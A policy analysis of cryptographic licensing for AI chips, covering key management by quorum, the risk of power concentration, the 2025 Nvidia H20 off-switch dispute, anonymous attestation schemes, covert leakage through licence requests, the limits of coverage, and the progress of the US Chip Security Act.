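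Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different parts of the world, strict physical access controls, and *hardware security modules*, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. Backups protect against destruction but increase the risk of theft. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen and a separate 1 per cent chance of being destroyed. Keeping three copies instead of one reduces the chance that all are destroyed from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

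A quorum can reduce both risks. Suppose nine members keep one key each, and each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed over the life of the chips. In a 1-of-9 scheme, there is a 37 per cent chance that a thief gets a key and can sign. In a 9-of-9 scheme, there is a 37 per cent chance that the group loses a key and can never sign again. In a 6-of-9 scheme, the chance that a thief gets enough keys to sign is about 1 in 870,000, and the chance that the group loses too many keys to sign is about 1 in 1,600.

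Those odds depend on the nine keys failing independently. If all nine governments bought the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key, so members should use different products. They should also create the shares jointly. If one government generated the whole key and handed out the shares, it could keep a copy and sign without the others.

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided into 20 batches, a thief with one key could license only 50,000 of them. But the authority would then have 20 keys to protect, and would gain little if it kept them all in the same vault.

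Theft of the signing key seems worse for safety than its destruction, but destruction seems worse for everybody who depends on the chips. If the public key is hardwired, replacing the chips is the only remedy for either.

### The power to refuse

A quorum limits what one member can do, but it doesn't limit what the group can do to everyone else. The argument that licensing concentrates power too much goes roughly like this:

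1. People and organisations come to depend on licensed chips or models and have no good substitute.
2. The authority can tell who is asking for a licence.
3. It can disable chosen users from any distance and at almost no cost, by not signing.
4. It can do this without the public finding out, for instance by blaming a technical fault.
5. Sooner or later, somebody with this power will use it against critics, competitors or other countries.

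If all five are true, the scheme is dangerous even if its founders have good intentions.

How much people would depend on licences is the least certain part. Aarne and Petrie would put these controls only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices, and a baseline ruleset would leave some computing out of the authority's reach. But a newspaper with no AI chips might still rely on a cloud company with thousands. If the licence covers only chips, the authority can't easily stop the newspaper without also stopping the cloud company's other customers. Licences for individual instances are easier to abuse because the precision that helps the authority stop a dangerous agent would also let it stop the newspaper's agents alone.

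Refusing a licence would take little effort, because an official would only have to remove a name from a list. To close a data centre today, a government has to send people there or order a company to cut the power, and many of those involved will know about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely to keep them from rogue actors. Kellerman responds in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that this would be an enormous transfer of power to the United States, and doubts that other countries would accept it.

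Complete secrecy would be difficult because the user would notice that the chip had stopped, though other people might not. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes American national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. It can't use them to make a company refuse a licence, but their number shows how routine secret legal orders to technology companies have become.

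Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling AI chips could be badly abused. They reply that governments will build one only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, in which case they would impose some form of control anyway. Shared keys could make that control less intrusive and less one-sided. This is a good reason to prefer a quorum of governments to a single one, but a weaker reason to build the system in advance, because a government could take over a finished licensing system in a much smaller emergency.

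A rule that applies to every chip, such as a limit on the size of training runs, gives the authority less opportunity to target one user. But it can't deal with a stolen chip, because it applies to all chips alike. A rule can also single out a user without naming them, for example by restricting a chip that only one country uses. Governments could ban certain kinds of future rule, but Aarne and Petrie aren't sure this is technically feasible.

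Petrie and colleagues describe *binding commitments*, which need no outside authority. A chip's owner commits it to a set of rules for a fixed period and can't change them until the period ends. Two rival companies could make matching commitments and renew them early, so each would have some warning if the other planned to stop. This gives no one the power to refuse authorisation, but it works only for owners who agree to be bound.

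**Courts.** A judge can order a regulator to issue a licence, but if the case took three months, a company that needed a new licence every week would have its AI switched off for about 12 weeks. The law could require the authority to keep renewing the licence until the appeal is over, except in an emergency. That would give officials a reason to call every case an emergency and dishonest operators a reason to appeal. A foreign company might have no right to appeal at all.

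**Public logs.** The authority could publish every licence it issues in a log that anyone can copy and nobody can alter undetected. Each entry is hashed, pairs of hashes are hashed together, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. A million chips with weekly licences would produce 52 million entries a year. The log's keeper could prove that one licence is among them with only 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

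If chips accepted only licences recorded in a public log, an authority couldn't secretly license its friends. But whoever kept the log could block a licence by refusing to record it, so chips should accept licences recorded in any of several independent logs. A log of licences also wouldn't show who had been refused, since a chip with no logged licence might just be switched off. Operators would need to log their requests too, and the authority would have to answer each one by a deadline. An unanswered request would then be public evidence of a refusal. This would make secret refusals much harder, but a government that didn't mind the publicity could still refuse licences.

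If the log is sorted by device number, its keeper can prove that a device has no licence. For example, showing that the entry for device 4711 is followed immediately by the one for device 4713 proves that device 4712 has none. This could reassure a government that chips its rival claims to have lost have not been licensed, provided the chips reject unlogged licences and everybody sees the same version of the log. The proof protects against favouritism, but it doesn't help an honest user whose licence the authority has refused.

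### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025, suspicion that Nvidia's H20 chip contained a hidden off-switch caused a diplomatic and commercial dispute, although nobody had produced public evidence of one. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks", according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

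The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts when it said that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely had "matured", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Neither report mentions any technical evidence from an H20. A company can also develop a technology without putting it in a particular chip. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. These included the Chip Security Act, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes text stating that the bill doesn't require a kill switch.

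Nvidia denied that anyone could use its chips' features to access or control them remotely. It then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects such controls even if a government requires them, calling them "a gift to hackers" and a single point of failure. It compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The hacking argument applies more strongly to stop commands than to licences. Someone who stole the key for a stop command could shut down every chip that obeyed it, but a stolen licensing key would only let them authorise chips to run. To shut down licensed chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or keep the authority offline. A licensing scheme would therefore still have a central point of failure, and requiring a quorum to sign can reduce that weakness but not remove it.

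Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and public trust suffered. A licensing key wouldn't decrypt anybody's messages, so the comparison applies less to privacy than to trust. The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer, because a licence is meant to allow remote control against the owner's wishes. An openly announced licence would at least let buyers know about the control before they paid. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers.

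The denial didn't settle the matter. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. China may also have wanted to help its own chip makers, so it's unclear how much fear of an off-switch contributed. Still, the episode supports Ansari's view that many states would reject a licence controlled from abroad. Giving China's regulator the key to chips sold in China might remove that objection, but it would defeat the purpose of an American export control.

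Nvidia has since moved closer to tracking its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across sites. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the company could meet the bill's tracking requirements. Nvidia's industry association had publicly called those requirements "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, November 2026) reported that Nvidia would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips were.

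The new requirement weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025 between hardware controls and optional software that the user controls, because software that a customer has to run isn't optional. It doesn't contradict Nvidia's statement about kill switches, since location reports can't switch a chip off. It also shows that a chip maker can impose conditions on foreign customers without a treaty or shared key.

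Rohlf (2024), a security practitioner, worries more that hardware controls on AI chips would fail, and compares them to digital rights management, which companies use to stop people copying films and games. The controls would have to be nearly perfect, because a hostile government would spend far more on breaking them than anyone spends on unlocking iPhones. A flaw shared by every chip would make the attack cheap, and the manufacturer would struggle to repair chips the attacker already had. At best, the attacker's costs would rise in proportion to the number of chips.

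Petrie's thousands of security blocks, proposed a year later, are meant to impose that kind of cost. Rohlf's criticism also makes the concentration of power look worse, because if a capable adversary breaks the lock and ordinary users don't, the authority loses its power over the operator that worried it most but keeps it over law-abiding companies.

### Handing the keys to a network

A public blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain under common rules, usually without a single owner. Computers around the world could hold shares of a licensing key and sign a licence whenever the network approved one, so no single official could refuse it. But people would still have to decide what the network approves, write its software and build its hardware.

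In many networks, people vote in proportion to the *tokens*, or digital assets, they hold. Suppose a network has a billion tokens worth a dollar each and needs two-thirds of the votes to approve a licence. An investor could buy a veto for about $334 million, or the power to issue licences for about $667 million. Buying so many tokens would push up the price, but the main attacker Petrie has in mind is a secret project with a billion dollars, which might find it easier to buy control of licensing than to break the chips.

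The people who maintain the software have less visible control. They can change who qualifies for a licence or accidentally introduce a bug that approves everyone. The computers' operators can reject an update, but probably few of them would read the code closely enough to find a reason to. If an update wrongly shut down a hospital's model, the hospital might have trouble finding anyone to sue.

If the network's computers keep their key shares in secure enclaves, its security also depends on Intel or AMD making enclaves that work. Researchers have already used forged attestation reports to join such networks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes a *permissionless* network, which anyone can join, from a decentralised one. If everyone who joins rents a machine from Google in the United States, one company and one government can reach the entire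 network.

Adding operators makes results more reliable, according to the same post, because one honest operator can notice when the others produce a different answer. But if each operator holds the same secret, every new one is another place to steal it from. A licensing network would therefore have to split its key with a threshold scheme, which is somewhat slower, and make sure that no single company hosted enough shares to sign.

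A public network has no good way to investigate an applicant. It can check automatically that a company has paid a fee or that an attestation report has a valid signature, but somebody outside the network has to report whether the company is a front for a smuggler, and that person then has much of the authority's power. The network looks better suited to keeping the log of issued licences, because the log contains no signing key to steal and each additional independent copy makes it harder to falsify.

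## What the authority learns about operators

A public log of licences would make favouritism hard to hide, but it would also let competitors and foreign spies watch how many chips a company was running. Even without a log, the authority sees every request, and it builds up a long record of requests from operators that must renew their licences every week.

| What the authority learns | Where it gets the information | Does the licence mechanism need it? |
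|---|---|---|
| Some device wants a licence | The request | Yes, if licences use nonces |
| Which device | A device ID | Only to refuse particular devices |
| When and how often it asks | The dates of the requests | No, but it is hard to hide |
| Where the device is | The operator, inspectors or signal timing | No |
| What software it runs | An attestation report | Only if the licence names a model |
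| What the operator uses it for | The operator or its customers | No |

Petrie's 2024 design needs the device ID because each licence works on only one chip. A regulator could also ask applicants about the chip's owner, location and purpose, but the design does not require this.

The timing of licence requests can reveal when an operator's chips are running, because an allowance of clock cycles runs down only while the chip is on. If a company that normally uses 5,000 weekly licences suddenly needs 10,000, the authority can guess that it has switched on another 5,000 chips. The company could blur the pattern by collecting a month's licences at once, but that would slow down revocation. The pattern would become visible again if the authority asked for proof that chips had used their old licences, which is Petrie's remedy for stockpiling. With a check before every query, as in one account of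 AIGovTool, the authority would learn exactly when people used the model.

Evidence for the last row of the table must come from outside the chip, and cloud companies already hold some of it. According to Ansari, their billing and operating records cover chip-hours, chip types, connections between chips, power draw and network traffic. Programs that analyse such signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, they could lead to many unnecessary investigations. If one job in 20 were training, and a program misclassified 5 per cent of both training and other jobs, half the jobs it flagged would not be training.

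### A renewal without a connection

The least revealing request contains only nonces. An employee carries them out of the building on a storage device and brings back the matching licences, so the chip never connects to the internet. The authority learns only how many circuits somebody wants to run and, unless the operator uses an intermediary, who sent the request. It can't tell whether the nonces came from a registered chip or a smuggled one.

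If each nonce is 16 bytes, a chip with 1,000 of Petrie's security circuits would send out 16 kilobytes at each renewal, and a chip with 10,000 would send out 160 kilobytes. Petrie's rough figure is 10 kilobytes.

Even 16 kilobytes of outgoing data is enough to worry the operator of a secure site. Someone who had tampered with the circuits at the factory could make them send encrypted secrets in place of random numbers (nonces). The chip's data passes through these circuits, so they might have access to something worth stealing. Nothing would appear to go wrong, because each circuit would store the number it had sent and accept the matching licence. Malicious software that swapped the nonces on their way out would be easier to catch, because the returned licences would not match the original nonces and the chip would stop.

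Two nonces could carry a 32-byte encryption key, which is all a spy would need if they already had an encrypted copy of a model. Stealing the weights themselves this way would take longer. A site with 10,000 chips, each with 1,000 circuits that renew twice a day, would send out 320 megabytes of nonces a day, enough to leak a 115-gigabyte model in about a year. With 10,000 circuits per chip, it would take about five weeks.

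Cryptographers ran into this problem in the 1980s while working on arms treaties. A monitoring device on another country's territory was supposed to send home only signed readings, but signatures in many schemes can carry a hidden message that the host country can't detect. Some schemes can hide a couple of hundred bits in one signature. Adding a signed attestation report to a licence request would therefore create another possible leak, even if the nonces were harmless.

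Petrie's predictable, counter-based nonces are much safer in this respect than random ones, which could carry stolen data. The site's staff can work out what the next nonce should be and block anything else, and if the authority signs licences in advance, the chip may not need to send anything. However, a predictable nonce identifies the circuit, while a random one hides which chip sent the request. For an air-gapped laboratory whose chips the authority has already registered, predictable nonces seem clearly better.

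### Proving membership without giving a name

An authority may want proof that a request comes from a genuine chip without needing to know which one. An early solution relied on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many computers that can sign attestation reports. The computer's owner could ask a trusted company for a certificate that didn't name the computer. But as *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) points out, the company knows whose computer it is and could tell whoever checks the reports.

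*Direct anonymous attestation* (DAA) removes the need to trust that company. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, published a scheme in which a device proves that it holds a valid certificate without showing it. The proof is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is a version of DAA with better ways to revoke devices. Brickell and Li (2010), in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, describe how it works:

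1. The device chooses a secret number, f. The manufacturer certifies f without seeing it.
2. To sign a message, the device picks a random value, B, and calculates K = B^f, in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work backwards from B and K to f.
3. The device sends B and K with a zero-knowledge proof that the f it used has a valid certificate.

Every signature uses a new B, so K changes each time, and nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same device. The basic signature is 257 bytes at a modern level of security.

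Anyone else who has f can break this privacy by calculating B^f for any signature and checking whether it equals K. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) describes an arrangement in which the manufacturer knows every secret in the hardware. Such a manufacturer could identify every request its devices ever made. A fault or a deliberate weakness in a chip could also reveal its identity. In *Anonymous Attestation with Subverted TPMs*, Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2017) argue that it is hardly possible to tell whether a TPM follows its protocol, and offer a version of DAA that protects privacy even when it doesn't.

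### Refusing a device that has no name

Suppose thieves steal 50 chips from a warehouse, and the owner reports the serial numbers so that the authority can stop licensing those chips. If every request is anonymous, the authority can't tell the thieves' requests from anyone else's, and the stolen chips can still produce valid proof that they belong to the approved group. The authority needs some way to recognise the stolen chips in order to refuse them.

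**Pseudonyms.** The authority can choose B instead of letting the device pick it. If every request in a given week must use the same B, a device produces the same K all week, so the authority can detect a chip that requests its weekly allowance twice. When the authority chooses a new B the next week, it can't link the chip's new K to the old one, so it can't recognise a stolen chip that it refused the week before. If B never changed, the authority could refuse the chip permanently, but it would also have the chip's full history, and one inspection could connect that history to a company.

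**Lists of compromised keys.** If an attacker extracts the key f from a chip and publishes it, the authority can add f to a list and refuse every signature that matches. This doesn't stop an attacker who keeps f private. Anyone with the list can also trace all earlier signatures from that key, which Brickell and Li intended as a penalty. The list doesn't help with the stolen warehouse chips, because nobody has extracted their keys.

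**Proofs of non-revocation.** EPID can also revoke a device whose key nobody knows, as long as the authority has one of its signatures. The authority publishes the B and K from that signature, and every device that wants a licence must prove that its own f did not produce them. The revoked device can't do this. Other devices stay anonymous, but must complete a separate proof for each signature on the revocation list.

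In Brickell and Li's example, a pirate uses an extracted key to obtain a code for unlocking films and builds the code into copying software. Investigators find the code, look up the signature that obtained it, and revoke that signature. A licensing authority could do the same if inspectors found a smuggled chip with a licence file on it. But the warehouse owner has only serial numbers, which anonymous signatures don't contain.

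EPID's designers write that there is no need to revoke a stolen or resold device, because it is still a valid device. A licensing scheme for AI chips does need to revoke such devices, since stolen and smuggled chips were the original reason for licensing.

An authority could probably get round this by collecting one signature from each chip at the factory and filing it under the serial number. If a chip were stolen, the authority would add its filed signature to a published revocation list. The authority would know who owned each chip but not which chips were requesting licences. But it could still identify a particular chip's requests by adding that chip's signature to the list and seeing whose request failed. Everyone would have to see the same list, so that the authority couldn't secretly send a different one to, say, a newspaper.

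The amount of computing seems manageable. A device normally needs four exponentiations, which are slow calculations, to sign a message. Each entry on the list adds three for the device and two for the authority. With 10,000 revoked chips, a device that could do 1,000 exponentiations a second would need about 30 seconds, which hardly matters once a week. To check a million such devices each week, the authority would need about 33 processor cores of the same speed. But each proof makes the message longer and adds random-looking numbers, which brings back the problem of hidden data at air-gapped sites.

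| Method | What the authority can refuse | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pseudonym | A second request in the same week | It can't refuse the device the next week |
| Permanent pseudonym | A known device, permanently | The authority can follow the device's whole history |
| List of compromised keys | A device whose key it has | It misses stolen devices and secret copies of keys |
| Proof of non-revocation | A device that made a known signature | Every other device has to do more work |

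*Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes another option, in which the issuer regularly changes its public key and only unrevoked devices can update their credentials. This is almost a periodic licence, so the issuer still needs a way to recognise the devices it wants to exclude.

### Anonymous location requests

Checking location raises the same conflict. In one flexHEG arrangement, the device sends a signal to a *landmark*, a trusted server in a known place, and times the reply. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device could do this without identifying itself, estimate its own location, and tell the authority only that it is in a permitted area. If the landmark did the timing instead, the device could delay its replies so that they were just fast enough to confirm that it was in the permitted area.

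If a device has to restrict itself unless it gets a reply, whoever runs the landmarks could disable a chip by ignoring its requests. Anonymity is meant to prevent this, because the landmark wouldn't know which requests to ignore. But Petrie and colleagues concede in a footnote that the authority could refuse to answer anonymous requests, so operators would have to identify themselves or lose the use of their chips.

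This objection is very hard to answer if one authority runs all the landmarks. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting devices trust landmarks that belong to several states. An operator could then use another country's server, as long as at least one country's server still answered anonymous requests. That would protect it from a single hostile government but not from a group of governments with the same policy.

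The request also reaches the landmark from an internet address that may point to the company. The operator could hide this address by sending the request through a relay, but the added delay would make the chip seem farther away. An extra 20 milliseconds on the round trip would add about 2,000 kilometres to the possible distance, making it impossible to confirm the chip's country in much of the world.

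Satellite broadcasts look more promising because the device doesn't have to request them and the satellite operator can't easily exclude one receiver. O'Gara and colleagues mention Galileo, the European navigation system, whose signals can carry proof that they are authentic. The data centre would need an antenna, and the chip might need a secure clock nearby to prevent anyone from recording the signals and replaying them later. A broadcast solves only part of the problem, because the report to the authority could still identify the chip.

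### Fewer inspections or more questions

Supporters of licensing present it as a way to avoid more intrusive oversight. Petrie argues that chip owners would probably prefer occasional, mostly automated reports to a system that let regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. CNAS says its proposals need no secret monitoring, and that tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for physical inspections. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip that enforces a rule itself needs to report less. A basic licence does have this advantage, because the authority can switch off a chip without knowing anything about the work it does.

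But both Petrie and CNAS would still require inspections. Petrie wants unannounced visits to check that chips are where they should be and that nobody has tampered with them. CNAS wants a way to track who owns each data-centre chip. Under David "davidad" Dalrymple's original, much more private plan for flexHEG, devices would enforce the rules perfectly and report nothing, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. As they developed the plan, Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody could justify trusting new hardware enough to give up inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

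A licence replaces some monitoring of what chips compute, but the authority must still know who has them. A register of chip holders would be sensitive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an agency with detailed information about AI activities would attract attackers, and that companies afraid of leaks might race ahead even faster. Military users would have particular reason to object.

The regulator is also likely to ask for more information over time. It might ask for each chip's location after a smuggling case, and for the names of cloud customers after a fraud. Each request might be reasonable, but a company that objected would have about a week before its chips stopped working. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that data be shared only with operators' knowledge and consent, but consent means little if refusing would shut down the operator's business.

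Existing proposals go beyond the basic licence. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would allow some American chip exports only if the chips help show whether they have been moved to a restricted region, or whether prohibited users have them or are using them for prohibited purposes. It recommends methods that don't reveal sensitive data. Bills in the US Congress would add location checks, and Ansari describes identity checks for cloud customers that cover their real owners, key staff and stated purpose. Petrie suggests that future security circuits could keep a signed record of the computations they allow. These proposals show demand for the information in every row of the table, though they don't prove that a licensing authority would collect everything it could.

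O'Gara and colleagues propose legal limits on what officials may see, court review, protection for whistleblowers and a review of the rules at least once a year. Their proposal would cover only the highest-risk hardware and exempt gaming chips, but they accept that the exemption might have to shrink if cheaper chips became able to train dangerous models. They also doubt that these powers would add much to the surveillance authoritarian governments already carry out. That is a fair point about those governments, but it is less reassuring for a country that doesn't yet have such surveillance.

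A chip can verify a licence's signature, but it can't control what the authority asks before signing. Dalrymple's plan would have banned future rules that made devices report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could enforce such a ban, partly because someone would have to define "phoning home" precisely in firmware that nobody could ever correct. They conclude that the best way to keep to the spirit of the plan is probably to let owners prove things about their chips, and perhaps make binding commitments, without any forced updates. An authority would learn much less from such chips, but it couldn't stop one by refusing to renew a licence.

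## How far a licence requirement would reach

Withholding a licence stops an AI system only if the system runs on a chip that needs one. To argue that licences could control dangerous AI, supporters have to show that:

1. dangerous uses of AI need advanced chips,
2. governments can bring most of those chips under licence, and
3. the remaining chips can't do the same work.

This argument is fairly strong for training. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually for weeks or months. The argument is weaker for deployment, because a finished model can run on very few chips.

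### How many chips a dangerous use needs

In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At four bits each, its parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A single AI server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it could hold the whole model. At the same precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and would fit on a high-end gaming card.

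The number of chips needed to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon needs only one copy of the model, but running a million agents at once takes far more hardware. If one eight-chip server can run 500 agents, a million agents would need 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, argues in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), that even if everybody had the software for artificial general intelligence, computing power would limit how many copies they could run.

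Chip licences look much better suited to harms that need scale, such as mass fraud, than to harms that a single copy of a model could cause. To control individual servers as well, an authority would have to license nearly everyone who owns one.

### Chips that would stay outside

At the start, the largest gap would be the chips already in use. An operator who bought an H100 in 2024 could keep running it without a licence unless they installed new firmware. The gap would shrink as companies bought new chips. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every AI chip sold from January 2029 needed a licence, the older chips would provide a sixteenth of the total by January 2033, even if none had worn out.

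But covering fifteen-sixteenths of capacity would stop a smaller share of misuse, because anyone who wants to avoid the check will look for a chip without one. Old chips would probably hold their resale value for that reason.

An American licence requirement wouldn't apply to new AI chips made by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Foster hopes to control the supply of the most advanced chips at its source, since six or eight friendly countries provide the machines and materials needed to make them. Congress is considering a measure of this kind, the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines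 in China.

Export bans also leave fewer chips for a licence to control. When an American company can't sell a chip to China, the buyer may get a Chinese one instead, which no American authority could switch off. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. A ban may still be the better way to slow Chinese AI, but with a ban in place, an American licence would affect little in China except smuggled chips.

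Unlicensed chips will also become more useful as models become more efficient. If the computing needed for a given task halved every year, then after three years 10,000 unlicensed chips could do what once took 80,000. Licensed chips would benefit from the same improvements, so the unlicensed ones might still fall behind. How much that helps depends on the harm. An attacker who breaks into networks competes against defenders, who could use better models on more chips. But if an old chip can run a model that explains how to make a pathogen, other people's better models don't offer much protection.

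### Weights that people already have

In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, and cost a tenth as much. It also reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on two coding tests.

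This gap limits how long withdrawing a closed model helps. Suppose the gap is six months, and in January a regulator withdraws a closed model because it can help design a pathogen. Laboratories could use the next six months to improve their screening of DNA orders, for example. By July somebody may have published an open model with the same ability, and refusing licences for the closed model would then achieve very little.

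Nobody can recall an open model, but chip licences could still limit where it runs. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of a cloud company that hosted it. To stop everyone else from running it on licensed chips, the authority would need licences that specify the workload. Because a list of banned hashes is easy to evade, the authority would have to list approved models instead, and every researcher who fine-tuned a harmless open model would have to apply for approval.

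An authority could act earlier by licensing chips for training only if the developer agreed not to publish the weights of a model that failed a safety test. This would probably be the most effective use of a licence against open weights. But it would work only on developers who needed licensed chips, and the companies that publish the best open models are in China.

### How long coverage would take

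Ansari reports that wide deployment would take about four years, after the 18 months to four years that CNAS estimates for development. If companies had started work when CNAS published in January 2024, licences could have covered most chips between mid-2029 and early 2032. Companies don't seem to have begun serious work. If they start in January 2027, the range becomes mid-2032 to early 2035.

A firmware update could arrive much sooner, within months by Petrie's rough estimates, if the chip's manufacturer cooperated. Foster, who has studied Nvidia's manuals, believes the company's GPU modules already contain a clock that could time a licence. But Foster finds Nvidia's public documents unclear about a debug mode that appears to bypass Secure Boot, and an exported chip with such a mode could skip the licence check.

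The owner also has to install the update. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for support would probably install it, but a smuggler with working chips would have no reason to. Firmware could therefore bring law-abiding operators under licence within a year or two, but the requirement would not reach most of the operators that export controls are meant to stop until they bought new hardware or their old chips became obsolete.

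### The Chip Security Act

The closest American lawmakers have come to a licence requirement is a bill to track exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (US Congress, 2025) in the House on 15 May 2025. Its official record lists seven other sponsors from both parties, including Foster.

The original version of the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that every advanced AI chip have a location-verification mechanism before it is exported. Exporters would have had to report any credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

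The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. In late June, Huizenga proposed adding a further revised version of the bill to the annual defence bill (US Congress, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

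| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A security mechanism, which could be an inspection | The same |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within one year | Optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
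| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The most important change is in what counts as a *chip security mechanism*. The June text names three:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements from an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another trusted firm that all the chips are accounted for;
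- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server.

Commerce could also accept other methods that gave it significant confidence that nobody had illegally diverted the chip. An American cloud company could therefore satisfy the rule by vouching for its own overseas chips, provided it showed that it kept continuous and secure control of them. That is reasonable for a company Commerce already trusts, but it gives up the main advantage of a cryptographic licence, which is that the authority doesn't have to rely on the operator's word.

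Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Foster describes a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection and was empty a week or two later.

Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Commerce could take two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so the requirement might not come until four years after the bill passed. Commerce could act sooner, and Rehman wants Americans to press it to do so.

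The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. An authority that investigated applicants before licensing their chips would need a far larger staff.

Supporters moved to add the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They planned to include it alongside the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China. Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim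 Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They report that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, but they mention no requirement for a way to disable them. If the final law keeps the June deadlines and takes effect around the end of 2026, Commerce would have to require some kind of tracking by the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030.

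### Finding a chip and switching it off

The 2025 bill left more room for switching chips off than the later versions did. It would have required Commerce to study ways to check what a chip was running, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. A cryptographic licence could fit that description. In a talk two weeks after the bill's introduction, Foster said it would require Commerce to study time-limited licences but would not mandate them. However, if Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate after the study, it would have had to require that mechanism within two years, so licences could have become compulsory without another vote in Congress.

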